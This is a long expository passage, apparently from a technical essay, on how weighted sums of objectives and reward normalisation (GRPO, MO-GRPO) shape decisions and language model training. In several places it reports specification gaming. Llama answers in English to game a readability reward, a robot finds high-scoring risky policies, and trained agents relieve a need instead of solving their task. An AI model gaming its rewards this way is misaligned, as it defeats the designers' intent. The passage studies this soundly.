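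In theory this gives the same exchange rates as adjusting the weights perfectly, because both methods divide an importance rating by the range it was meant for. The disagreement is about which judgement people can make more reliably. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had already described the two approaches in 1978. Analysts could ask for trade-offs instead of importance, or they could keep asking about importance and fix the scale to a plausible set of options.

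Monat tested global scaling on 42 graduate students and staff at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, using the same cars at prices near $23,000. With global scales and importance ratings, everyone's weights put the Accord first and the Saturn ahead of the Cavalier. With local scales and swing weights, 41 of 42 still put the Accord first, but six put the Cavalier ahead of the Saturn. Two thirds of participants preferred giving importance ratings, and about a fifth preferred swing weights.

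A similar experiment with televisions found a larger gap between the methods. Global scaling always ranked the second and third sets as Monat expected, while swing weighting did so for 77 per cent of people. The prices differed by only $19. Among people for whom the methods agreed, the median swing weight on price was 0.10. Among the rest it was 0.32, the same as their median importance rating, so they seem to have mistaken the swing question for another question about importance. An experiment with guitars found almost no difference between the methods, because few people gave price a high swing weight.

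This is decent evidence that swing questions confuse some people, but the case for global scales is weaker than it looks. Monat deliberately chose situations in which local scaling was likely to fail. He also decided which answers were right. The Cavalier was $100 cheaper than the Saturn, and someone might reasonably prefer saving $100 to the Saturn's one extra mile per gallon and one extra point of style.

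The ends of a global scale are also uncertain. The car prices that Monat's participants called terrible ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. Suppose two people call $18,000 excellent and give price a weight of 0.4, but one calls $30,000 terrible and the other $60,000. A dollar then counts three and a half times as much for the first person as for the second. That is right only if each person had their own range in mind when rating the importance of price. Monat believes that people do have such ranges in mind but says this needs testing. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than weights for the ranges they presented. Monat replies that those intuitive ranges were actually local.

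How people set the ends of a scale also depends on their experience. In the television and guitar experiments, people who knew the product well mostly took the ends from things they had owned or read about. People who didn't know it imagined the ends in 21 of their 30 responses. A designer who has never seen a system's best or worst behaviour would also have to imagine them.

### Can we learn the weights from choices?

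The driving researchers adjusted their reward functions until the car behaved well, so they didn't have to state what any weight meant. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) discusses a more systematic version, in which people rate whole options, such as paying $100 to reduce their yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000. An analyst can then calculate the exchange rate between money and risk from the ratings. Baron notes that this works if the trade-offs don't depend on irrelevant things such as the range of options.

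People's purchases suggest that the weight they give to price does depend on the range of prices. *Range Dependent Attribute Weighting Consumer Choice* (2022) reports a laboratory experiment that varied the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products. Raising prices in a way that widened the range led people to buy more. The study attributes this to relative thinking, in which a given price difference seems smaller when prices vary more. It estimates that the effect could raise the average participant's willingness to pay by around 17 per cent.

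Someone who scaled prices from 0 to 1 across the available options and never changed the weight would behave this way, because each dollar would cover less of the scale as the range grew. So learning weights from choices doesn't avoid the error found in stated weights, and may build it into the exchange rate. The result is also hard to reconcile with Monat, because people who judged prices on a fixed global scale would not react to the range.

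Even if every choice is reliable, a few choices are not enough to determine the weights exactly, so an algorithm has to make recommendations while the weights are uncertain. One common rule minimises maximum regret. For each option, it finds the weights consistent with the choices so far that put the option furthest behind the best one. It then recommends the option whose worst shortfall is smallest.

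*On the Variation of Max Regret with Respect to the Scaling* (Wilson, 2023) shows that the result of this rule can depend on the currency unit. A firm is choosing between two versions of a product. Version A scores 20 for reputation and makes 2 euros per unit, and version B scores 44 and makes 1 euro. The firm has said only that A is at least as good as a third version that scores 24 and makes 1 euro, so a euro is worth at least 4 points of reputation.

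If the weights add up to 1, the weight on reputation can be anything from 0 to 1/5. A does worst at 1/5, where it trails B by

(1/5)·(44 − 20) + (4/5)·(1 − 2) = 4

B does worst at 0, where it trails A by 1. So the rule recommends B.

Now count profit in cents. The firm's statement means the same as before, but the weight on reputation can now be anything up to 25/26. A's worst shortfall is

(25/26)·(44 − 20) + (1/26)·(100 − 200) ≈ 19

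and B's is 100. The rule now recommends A, although neither the products nor the firm's preferences have changed.

The possible exchange rates are the same in both versions, but the unit changes how a shortfall under one exchange rate compares with a shortfall under another. If we measure every shortfall in euros, A can be up to 5 worse than B, and B up to 1 worse than A. In points of reputation, A can be up to 20 worse, but B's shortfall has no limit, because a euro might be worth any number of points. Making the weights add up to 1 is a compromise between these two measures, and counting in cents moves the compromise towards points. Wilson thinks that some normalisation is usually necessary but finds no neutral one, for much the same reasons that made the robot's exchange rate depend on Reckless. He therefore derives limits on how far rescaling can change the regrets.

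### How recent methods handle scale

Scale can also distort the learning itself. Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, call weighting objectives by hand "complex and error-prone". They learn the weights by showing people two explanations of a step in a puzzle and asking which is easier to follow. The objectives are counts, such as the number of facts and rules an explanation uses, and a lower weighted sum is better. After each answer, the algorithm updates every weight:

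new weight = old weight + step size × (count in rejected explanation − count in chosen explanation)

Suppose someone prefers an explanation with 8 facts and 1 rule to one with 4 facts and 3 rules. The weight on facts falls by 4 steps and the weight on rules rises by 2. The weight on facts changes more only because there are more facts. If we first divide the fact counts by 8 and the rule counts by 3, the larger count in each pair, the weight on facts falls by 0.5 and the weight on rules rises by 0.67.

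Foschini and colleagues tested four ways of handling scale on simulated users: leaving the objectives unscaled, or dividing each one by an estimate of its worst value, by its largest value seen so far, or by its larger value in the current pair. The last did best on average. Dividing by the estimated worst value is the standard method, but it did badly because the estimates were too high, which squeezed the scaled values into a small part of the range.

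They then tested their full method, which also chooses more informative pairs, on 30 people solving Sudoku. After 30 comparisons, people preferred its explanations to the shortest available ones 71 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for an older learning method. We can't tell from this how much of the improvement came from handling scale better.

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people from academic communities to compare the results of hypothetical policies for allocating donor hearts. The algorithm put six objectives on 0-to-1 scales with fixed ranges, but participants saw the results in years, percentages and miles. Each person answered about 40 questions. The average weights included 0.37 for years of life gained per donor heart, 0.28 for survival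 on the waiting list and 0.04 for the distance a heart travels.

These weights mean little without the ranges. An appendix gives them in the instructions for language models that tried to predict people's answers. Life years run from 5 to 22, survival from 50 to 100 per cent and distance from 0 to 1,000 miles. One extra year of life adds 0.37/17 = 0.022 to the weighted sum, and each extra mile subtracts 0.04/1,000 = 0.00004. With the average weights, an extra year of life therefore offsets about 540 extra miles, or a loss of about 4 percentage points of survival.

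The wide ranges protect against the mistake in Monat's car example. Across the four policies that Zilberstein and colleagues compared, survival varied only from 87.3 to 87.6 per cent, while life years varied from 4.5 to 10.2. At the learned exchange rates, the difference of 0.3 percentage points in survival is worth less than a tenth of a life year. Rescaling both objectives to the range of these four policies while keeping the same weights would have made that difference worth 4.3 life years.

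Zilberstein and colleagues also asked each person 10 further questions to check the learned weights. The weighted sum predicted 76 per cent of the answers, or 80 per cent excluding pairs that people found too close to call. For the 13 people who had explained their choices in writing, the sum predicted 82 per cent, while language models given the explanations predicted at most 79 per cent. These results are good support for adding the objectives within the ranges people saw, but the experiment used only one set of ranges, so it can't rule out the relative thinking found in shoppers.

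The main result also depends on where the scales start. The current American policy scores 0.308 on the learned sum and the best possible policy with perfect foresight scores 0.466, so Zilberstein and colleagues report that current policy achieves 66 per cent of the optimum. Their own policy achieves 95 per cent. If the scale for life years started at 0 instead of 5, with each year worth the same as before, every score would rise by 0.109 and current policy would achieve 73 per cent, though the ranking of the policies would stay the same.

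## What does an objective still mean once it is weighted and added?

Even with well-chosen weights, an objective keeps only part of its meaning in a sum. A positive weight preserves the objective's ranking of outcomes that are equal on every other objective. If two policies both move 300 parcels an hour, the warehouse robot follows the one with fewer breakages, whatever positive value the exchange rate k has. The weight also preserves the relative sizes of changes in the objective, so going from four breakages to two still counts twice as much as going from one to none.

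But everything else is rarely equal, and a sum lets a large enough gain on one objective compensate for any loss on another. At k = 45, moving 45 extra parcels makes up for one breakage, and moving 45,000 makes up for a thousand. The designer may not have intended this when writing the objective.

### Prohibitions become prices

Suppose the manager's instruction was "don't break anything". With k above 100, the robot obeys by following Careful, but only because no other policy gains more than 100 parcels per breakage. If the designer sets k to 1,000 to be safe, and the robot later finds a shortcut that moves 1,500 parcels an hour with one breakage, the shortcut scores 500 and Careful scores 200. A large enough weight can have the same effect as a ban on breakages when the options are known, but no finite weight can do so for every possible set of options.

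Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed weights are usually the wrong tool for non-negotiable requirements. One of their examples is a language model that must never give unsafe responses. If it is trained on a weighted sum, it may give a few unsafe responses in return for a modest gain in helpfulness, without anyone having stated that trade. They also worry about accountability, because anyone can check whether a model meets a stated limit and see when that limit is relaxed. Lowering a weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning.

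### Targets become something to exceed

Suppose the delivery vans can take only 200 parcels an hour, so Careful moves as many as the warehouse needs. With k = 45, the robot still follows Medium. It breaks one thing an hour to move 100 extra parcels that no van can collect, because the sum gives the 300th parcel the same value as the first.

A sum also gives partial credit for falling short. Knox and colleagues consider rewarding a self-driving car for the proportion of the route it completes. A car that always stops halfway then has the same average score as one that completes half its trips and never sets out on the rest. They would much rather use the second car as a taxi. They add that a linear sum may be wrong altogether if success means reaching the destination without a collision, since the sum rewards arriving and avoiding collisions separately.

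Systems can drift from their targets even when nobody has written their objectives as a sum. *BioBlue* (2025) found that language models in long interactions with several objectives seemed to stay within the bounds at first, but gradually shifted towards maximising one objective without limit.

### Zero stops meaning "no harm"

Zero breakages is a natural boundary between doing harm and doing none, but it has no effect on which option a weighted sum ranks highest, because adding a constant to an objective shifts every option's total equally. If the designer instead counts breakages avoided out of four, Fast gets 0 and Careful gets 4, and the robot behaves exactly as before, even though Fast's breakages are now scored as missed benefits rather than harms.

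This matters when an objective can go past zero. Suppose the robot can also mend damaged goods, and the designer counts each repair as minus one breakage. If two policies move the same number of parcels, one that breaks four things and mends five then scores higher than one that breaks and mends nothing, although the owners of the four broken things might disagree with that ranking.

### Options that no weights select

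Positive weights always select a policy on the Pareto front, but some policies on the front are not selected by any weights. Suppose an engineer adds a policy called Steady, which moves 240 parcels an hour with 0.6 breakages (for example, a box that loses 60 per cent of its value counts as 0.6). No other policy does at least as well on both objectives, so Steady is on the front.

| Policy | Parcels | Breakages | Sum at k = 45 | Sum at k = 99 | Sum at k = 101 | Sum at k = 150 |
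|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 400 | 4 | 220 | 4 | −4 | −200 |
| Medium | 300 | 1 | 255 | 201 | 199 | 150 |
| Steady | 240 | 0.6 | 213 | 180.6 | 179.4 | 150 |
| Careful | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Steady does at least as well as Medium when 240 − 0.6k ≥ 300 − k, so k must be at least 150. It does at least as well as Careful when 240 − 0.6k ≥ 200, so k must be at most 66.7. No value of k meets both conditions. But a manager who says "at most 0.6 breakages an hour, and otherwise as many parcels as possible" gets Steady, because Fast and Medium break the rule and Careful moves fewer parcels.

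A graph with breakages on the horizontal axis and parcels on the vertical axis shows why. The exchange rate k is the slope of a straight line, and the robot follows the last policy that the line touches as it slides upwards. The robot's choice changes at exchange rates of 100, the slope of the line from Careful to Medium, and 33.3, the slope of the line from Medium to Fast. At 0.6 breakages, the line from Careful to Medium is at 260 parcels. Steady is 20 parcels below it, in a dent in the front, so a line sliding upwards always passes Steady before it passes at least one of those two policies.

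The policies that weights can select are therefore those on the front's convex hull, the outline of a rubber band stretched around all the points. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, argue geometrically that varying the weights produces points from every part of the front only when the front is convex, which here means it has no dents. If the front is one big dent, weights can select only its two ends, as the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) illustrates. According to *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), engineers deciding where to put material in a structure to make it both light and stiff find fronts made up of several segments. Each segment seems to have no dents, but joining them can create one in the whole front.

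It is less clear how often this matters in AI systems. *Harmony Harness* (2026) tuned agent harnesses, the software that connects a language model to its tools and instructions, for several objectives at once. On one benchmark, the Pareto front contained only two harnesses in the early rounds, and by the last round a single harness was best on both objectives. A weighted sum loses nothing in that case, because any positive weights would select the same harness.

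A rule that allows less compensation can select an option that lies in a dent. *Compensation and Weights for Trade-offs in Engineering Design* (Scott and Antonsson, 2005) treats the degree of compensation as a separate choice from the weights, and shows that the same weights can select different options at different degrees of compensation. For the robot, suppose both objectives are on 0-to-1 scales, with a weight of 0.1 on parcels and 0.9 on avoiding breakages. The weighted sum gives Careful 0.9, Steady 0.785 and Medium 0.725. If we instead raise each score to the power of its weight and multiply the results, Careful gets 0 because its parcel count is the lowest and so scores 0, Medium gets 0.72 and Steady wins with 0.74. So calling avoiding breakages "nine times as important" doesn't determine what the robot should do until someone also decides how far one objective can make up for the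 other.

### Small changes in a weight, large changes in behaviour

The robot follows Medium at k = 99 and Careful at k = 101. This 2 per cent increase in the penalty for a breakage eliminates the only breakage but also reduces the number of parcels by a third. The robot skips Steady, which would have been a compromise.

Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which every weight misses. The task is to make cos x as small as possible, for x between 0 and a quarter turn, while keeping sin x below some limit. With a limit of 0.6, the best solution has sin x = 0.6 and cos x = 0.8. Suppose we try to find it by minimizing

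cos x + c·sin x

If c is below 1, the minimum is at cos x = 0 and sin x = 1, which breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at cos x = 1 and sin x = 0, which gives up far more than necessary. At c = 1, both ends have a total of 1, which is lower than the 1.4 at the solution we want. The usual way to choose c is to set it to the rate at which cos x and sin x trade off at the desired solution, which is 0.75. But at c = 0.75, that solution maximizes the total instead of minimizing it.

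Ramirez and colleagues also tried fixed weights on a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. Of 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude, the 14 smallest left the average near 50 per cent and the six largest raised it to 75 per cent or more. The model that came closest to the target was 74 per cent accurate, against 84 per cent for a method that adjusts the weight during training until the average reaches its target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15, but every attempt means training a model again. The underlying difficulty, described in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), is that there is no straightforward relation between an objective's weight and the value the objective ends up with.

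Removing the dents helps only partly. Suppose the robot could run at any speed and move 200 + 100·√b parcels an hour with b breakages, for b up to 4. This is a smooth curve through Careful, Medium and Fast. With both objectives on 0-to-1 scales, evenly spaced weights give these results:

| Weight on breakages | Parcels | Breakages |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20% or 30% | 400 | 4 |
| 40% | 350 | 2.25 |
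| 50% | 300 | 1 |
| 60% | 267 | 0.44 |
| 70% | 243 | 0.18 |
| 80% | 225 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 211 | 0.01 |

Raising the weight from 10 to 30 per cent changes nothing, but raising it to 40 per cent removes almost half the breakages. Das and Dennis trace this to the link between the weights and the slope of the Pareto front. To get evenly spread results, a designer often has to space the weights very unevenly.

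### Mixing policies

A designer who cares only about averages has no reason to choose Steady, because the robot can do better by alternating between Medium and Careful. If it follows Medium for 60 per cent of its hours and Careful for the other 40 per cent, it averages 260 parcels and 0.6 breakages an hour, which is 20 more parcels than Steady with the same number of breakages. More generally, if no positive weights select an option, some mixture of other options does at least as well on average on every objective and better on at least one.

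But the sum doesn't determine which mixture to use. At k = 100, Medium, Careful and every mixture of the two score 200. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) study a small task where this ambiguity is total. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and as much of the rest as it can in a corridor between them. From the corridor it must enter one of the rooms, and from a room it can stay or go back to the corridor. If the agent chooses each move by coin toss, it spends a third of its time in each place, which solves the task.

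Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each moment in the corridor and a reward equal to the room's weight for each moment in either room. If both weights are below 1, it spends half its time in the corridor, which leaves too little time for the two rooms. If one weight is above 1 and higher than the other, it stays in that room permanently. If both weights equal 1, every policy scores the same, so the weights don't determine which one the agent follows.

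Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the task by letting the weights change while the agent acts. The weight on a room rises when the agent has spent too little time there and falls when it has spent enough, and the agent switches policy as a weight passes 1. In a larger version with four regions to monitor, all 100 test runs met the requirements over 200,000 steps. But these weights measure how far the agent has fallen behind in each room, and no longer how much the room matters.

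The guarantee also covers only long-run averages. The robot's mixture breaks one thing in each Medium hour, which exceeds a limit of 0.6 if the limit applies to each hour separately. If every hour's parcels belong to a different customer, three customers in five get worse treatment than Steady would have given them, and the other two get better. And some choices, such as which of two bridges to build, can't be mixed at all.

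### Counting one concern twice

An objective's effective weight also depends on what else is in the sum. Suppose the designer has priced a breakage at 45 parcels and then adds customer complaints as a third objective, at 30 parcels each. If every breakage leads to two complaints and nothing else causes any, the sum is

parcels − 45·breakages − 30·(2·breakages) = parcels − 105·breakages

The robot switches from Medium to Careful, although it would have followed Medium with either penalty alone. This is a mistake if the price of a complaint was meant to cover the damage the customer is complaining about. If the price covers only the time staff spend answering, 105 may be the right rate.

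Real objectives usually overlap only partly. Knox and colleagues describe a driving reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both count collision damage to the car. But the collision penalty also covers injuries, and the repair penalty also covers wear from rough driving, so dropping either would lose something. They suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and repairs to the car, then removing the repairs because the repair penalty already counts them. This isn't always easy, and it is harder when the objectives are scores from trained models, which don't come with a list of what they count.

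### Prices outside the range where someone set them

The rate of 45 parcels per breakage was based on an average cost of 90 euros. Suppose the robot finds it can move 350 parcels an hour by stacking them very high. Nothing breaks until the stack collapses, which happens once in 1,000 hours and destroys 1,000 things. That averages one breakage an hour, so the policy scores 350 − 45 = 305 and beats Medium's 255. In the sum, one collapse counts the same as 1,000 separate breakages over 1,000 hours, even if a collapse would put the warehouse out of business.

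Testing would probably not reveal the problem. A 40-hour trial has only about a 4 per cent chance of including a collapse, and without one the manager sees 350 parcels an hour and no breakages. Knox and colleagues warn that tuning a reward by trial and error can fit it to the situations in the tests, with unknown effects elsewhere. They also suspect that designers usually train the final system for longer than the versions they used for tuning, which gives it more opportunity to find policies that nobody considered when setting the weights.

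Ramirez and colleagues similarly argue that a weight may work for one task or network but fail on another, because its effect depends on the scale and shape of all the functions in the sum. A limit such as "at most 0.6 breakages" carries over more easily because it is in the objective's own units. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (Jakob and Blume, 2014) suggests that experts may also find such limits easier to estimate than weights, which are more abstract.

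### A defence of prices

Replacing a ban with a finite penalty is less of a fault than it sounds, because anyone who makes consistent trade-offs under risk does the same. Under the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, there is always a break-even chance of a crash, which Knox and colleagues calculated for the driving rewards. Accepting the axiom therefore means giving a crash a finite penalty, with or without a weighted sum. Knox and colleagues observe that people seem to make this kind of judgement when they drive on ordinary days but refuse to in severe weather.

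A ban on breakages that no number of parcels can outweigh has strange results. Suppose Careful actually has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking something each hour, and another policy has a slightly smaller chance but moves only one parcel an hour. A robot that puts avoiding breakages before everything else must choose the second policy, and would rather be switched off than follow either. The number of parcels would matter only when two policies were exactly equally risky. Someone who says "don't break anything" probably means that breakages should have a very large weight, or that the risk of them should stay below a very low limit.

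Governments even put a price on the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which makes it worth spending $116 to reduce one person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000. That is a sensible way to decide about crash barriers. But the figure applies to small risks, so it doesn't imply that a certain death is acceptable for $11.6 million. Jakob and Blume point out that expressing everything in costs amounts to a weighted sum, and object that the conversion often distorts the original goals. Eckersley's doubts about exchange rates between ethical values would apply to this conversion too.

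Hard limits also have drawbacks. A limit of 0.6 breakages would rule out a policy that moves 390 parcels with 0.61 breakages in favour of Steady, which moves 240. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is often the better choice for a preference with no clear threshold, and object to penalties only when a requirement is non-negotiable. That distinction seems right, though designers may disagree about which requirements are non-negotiable.

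A designer can also recover much of an objective's meaning by curving its utility function before adding it. If the vans take only 200 parcels, the designer can count parcels moved only up to 200 in the first term, and Careful then wins for any positive k. To restore the boundary at zero, the designer can score breakages and repairs separately, subtracting 45 parcels for each breakage and adding 10 for each repair. Breaking four things and mending five then scores −130, well below the 0 for doing neither.

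A penalty that grows faster than the number of breakages deals with both Steady and the collapsing stack. Suppose the sum for each hour is

U = parcels − 100·breakages²

Fast scores −1,200, Medium 200, Steady 204 and Careful 200, so the robot follows Steady. Alternating between Medium and Careful averages 200, so it no longer beats Steady. The penalty for a collapse now equals 100 million parcels, or 100,000 for each of the 1,000 hours, so the robot won't stack parcels high. But Steady scores highest only when the coefficient is between about 94 and 111, so the designer still has to choose it carefully. Because the terms are still added, no curve can represent a preference about which outcomes occur together, such as the manager's wish to avoid hours that are bad in both respects.

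Curving a reward doesn't guarantee that a system will learn the intended behaviour either. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) trained agents with a reward for relieving a need, and proved that the total reward they could collect this way was capped. In both tasks, the agents learned to relieve the need and left the task unsolved, although solving it would have brought them more reward. A modest penalty for resetting the need was enough to get them to do the task again.

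## Which reward dominates when a language model is trained on a sum?

The warehouse manager knew what each policy would achieve before choosing one, but a language model in training learns from responses it has just written. The spread of each reward therefore depends on the prompt and on how good the model already is, so the same weights can produce very different trade-offs within a single training run.

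### How GRPO turns a sum into an update

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a widely used method of training language models by reinforcement learning. For each prompt it has five steps:

1. The model writes a group of responses, often 8 or 16.
2. Each reward function scores every response, and the program adds up the scores for each response.
3. The program subtracts the group's average total from each total.
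4. It divides each result by the standard deviation of the totals. The number this gives is the response's advantage, which measures how much better it scored than the rest of its group.
5. The program adjusts the model so that responses with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. A larger advantage means a stronger push.

If R is a response's total reward, already including any fixed weights, then

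A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Suppose a model writes four translations of a sentence, and two reward functions score their accuracy and readability from 0 to 1:

| Translation | Accuracy | Readability | Total | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage if we standardise each reward first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 | −1.22 | −0.11 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.60 | 1.28 | −0.50 | 0.03 |
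| C | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 1.49 | −0.08 |

GRPO pushes the model hardest towards D, the least accurate translation. Readability has a standard deviation of 0.148 in this group and accuracy only 0.037, so readability determines the order of the totals. Step 4 doesn't correct this, because it divides all four totals by the same number.

### Why the reward with the wider spread dominates

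Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. Let σi be the standard deviation of reward Ri, let σ be the standard deviation of the total, and let Xi be the sum of Ri's covariances with the other rewards. The advantage is the total minus a constant, divided by σ, so

Cov(Ri, A) = Cov(Ri, R1 + ... + RK)/σ = (σi² + Xi)/σ

The advantage has a standard deviation of 1. Dividing the covariance by σi therefore gives the correlation:

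Corr(Ri, A) = (σi² + Xi)/(σi·σ)

If the rewards are uncorrelated, Xi is zero and each reward's correlation with the sum is σi/σ. With two uncorrelated rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, σ is √(1 + 25) = 5.10, so the correlations are 1/5.10 = 0.20 and 5/5.10 = 0.98. Their squares, 0.04 and 0.96, are the rewards' shares of the variance, as in the league tables.

Ichihara and colleagues propose standardising each reward within the group before adding:

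A = Σ (Ri − mean of Ri)/σi

This method, called MO-GRPO, gives each term a standard deviation of 1. If the K rewards are uncorrelated, their sum has a standard deviation of √K, and each reward has a correlation of 1/√K with the sum. For two rewards, that correlation is 0.71, whatever their original spreads. In the translation example, training now reinforces C, a compromise, most strongly.

This way, two rewards always have equal correlations with the sum, even if they are correlated with each other. With three or more, rewards that are correlated with each other still gain influence, as teaching and administration did in the dean's index.

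### Bandits, translation and instructions

Ichihara and colleagues first tried the method on a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of options, here 50, each with a hidden value. Three rewards measured this value with noise, which had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second reward also subtracted a tenth of the first. With groups of eight, over 5,000 steps and five random seeds, GRPO improved the two less variable rewards slowly or not at all. MO-GRPO improved all three and found a better policy sooner. The experiment shows that standardising can stop a noisy reward from dominating precise ones. It doesn't show how well standardising handles conflicting goals, because all three rewards favour the same options on average.

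The translation experiments did involve a conflict. Ichihara and colleagues trained three small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy (BLEURT, which compares a translation with a reference) and one for readability. They then had GPT-4o-mini compare the results with the original model's translations. Here are the results for two of the models:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | How often the judge preferred it to the original |
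|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | none | 0.66 | 0.70 | – |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Llama | none | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

For the third model, Qwen, the judge's preference was 53.0 per cent after GRPO and 88.8 per cent after MO-GRPO.

Llama raised its readability score by answering in English instead of Japanese. Asked for an easily readable Japanese translation of a sentence about technology and working from home, it replied in simple English that "our lives have changed a lot because of technology". This reply scored 0.99 for readability because an English sentence contains no difficult Japanese words. The MO-GRPO version answered in Japanese and scored 0.40 for readability, but its accuracy was 0.69, compared with 0.57 for the English reply.

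The same thing happened when Llama translated into Chinese. Before training, 14.7 per cent of its outputs were not in Chinese. This share rose to 68.7 per cent with GRPO and fell to 5.6 per cent with MO-GRPO. With Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division in step 4, it rose to 70.7 per cent. That fits the derivation, because dividing every total by the same number does not change the correlations.

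Ichihara and colleagues then added a heavy penalty for text that wasn't Chinese. Non-Chinese outputs fell to 1.2 per cent with GRPO and 0.6 per cent with MO-GRPO. The judge's preference for the trained model rose from 33.2 to 71.5 per cent with GRPO, and from 71.7 to 74.0 per cent with MO-GRPO. So most of MO-GRPO's advantage came from avoiding a loophole that one extra rule could close, although a designer can write that rule only after noticing the loophole.

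The last experiment trained models to follow instructions. One reward came from a model that tends to favour long answers, and the other favoured answers close to the length of a reference. GRPO raised Qwen's score from the reward model from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left Qwen's scores almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44, and Llama's hardly moved either. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when two important rewards conflict. But we can't tell from these scores whether MO-GRPO balanced the rewards well or the training achieved nothing, and a designer who cared more about quality than length might prefer GRPO's result.

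In tests on two larger models, GRPO caused no clear conflict in one and a small loss of accuracy in the other. *CAT-Translate* (2026) has since used MO-GRPO to train compact Japanese–English translation models on several rewards.

### An exchange rate that changes with every prompt

MO-GRPO gives every reward the same weight after standardising. Ichihara and colleagues recognise that this is a problem when priorities differ, as they might between safety and style, and suggest multiplying each standardised reward by a weight wi. Standardising divides each reward by its standard deviation σi, so a fixed weight wi on the standardised reward is a weight of wi/σi on the raw one. In the translation example with equal weights, the exchange rate is 0.148/0.037 = 4, so a gain of 0.01 in accuracy offsets a loss of 0.04 in readability. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.10 on the next prompt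 and readability 0.05, the same gain offsets a loss of only 0.005, so accuracy is worth an eighth as much relative to readability even though the designer's priorities haven't changed.

The warehouse robot had this problem when an engineer added Reckless to its list of policies. In language model training, the model generates new options at every step. As it learns, its responses also get more similar scores on the rewards it has mastered, which raises the weight on any remaining differences.

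One alternative is to measure each reward's spread once and keep it fixed. Ichihara and colleagues tried this with means and standard deviations from an older set of translations. The model didn't exploit the readability reward, and the results were only slightly worse than with MO-GRPO. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating it for each group. This matters because a fixed scale also keeps the exchange rate fixed.

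They still prefer MO-GRPO, partly because the spreads differ between kinds of text. But these differences partly cancel in the exchange rate. In their figures for Sarashina, the spread of readability divided by the spread of accuracy is between 2.2 and 3.0 for literature, news, social media and speech. However, those figures describe variation between different sentences, and responses to one prompt could vary differently.

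A changing exchange rate doesn't have to be incoherent, since it can come from a fixed but curved preference. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out what GRPO maximises when there is a single pass-or-fail reward. If the model passes with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). In the ideal case of a very large group, dividing by it has the same effect as maximising the average over prompts of

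2·arcsin(√p)

instead of the average of p. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.99. The same argument applies to each term when we standardise several pass-or-fail rewards separately, so the model is maximising a weighted sum of these curves.

This gives the drifting rate a meaning, but perhaps not one a designer would choose. A small gain in a pass rate counts five times as much at 99 per cent as at 50 per cent. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer such a curve to the pass rate p itself. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) proposes correcting this by adjusting the weight of each standardised reward according to how far the model has mastered it.

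### One failure in sixteen

Suppose 15 of 16 responses pass a formatting check. The mean is 15/16 = 0.94 and the standard deviation is √(15/16 × 1/16) = 0.24. After standardising, each pass scores 0.26 and the one failure scores

(0 − 0.9375)/0.242 = −3.87

No response in a group of 16 can have a more extreme score. (Some programs use a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which gives −3.75.) The score is the same whether a pass earns 1 point or 0.01. If all 16 responses pass, the standard deviation is zero and the check has no effect on the update, but a single failure restores its full effect.

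If we add a second reward for correctness, which half the responses earn, a correct response scores 1 after standardising and a wrong one scores −1. If the badly formatted response is correct, its advantage is 1 − 3.87 = −2.87. A wrong response with good formatting has an advantage of −1 + 0.26 = −0.74. So training pushes almost four times as hard against the correct answer with a formatting mistake as against the well-formatted wrong answer. In a raw sum with equal weights, both responses total 1 and get the same advantage.

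Whether this is a fault depends on how reliable the check is. A strong push against the one dangerous response in 16 is probably what the designer wants if the check reliably detects dangerous advice. But if the check occasionally makes mistakes, the strongest push in the group may result from an error.

Continuous scores have the same problem when the responses are nearly tied. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus noise. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences, which helps when the rewards are reliable but does harm when they are noisy and close together. When a learned reward model scored the responses, leaving out the division improved both their quality and their variety. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's update for a prompt. The bound is inversely proportional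 to the variance of the rewards, so halving the standard deviation quadruples it.

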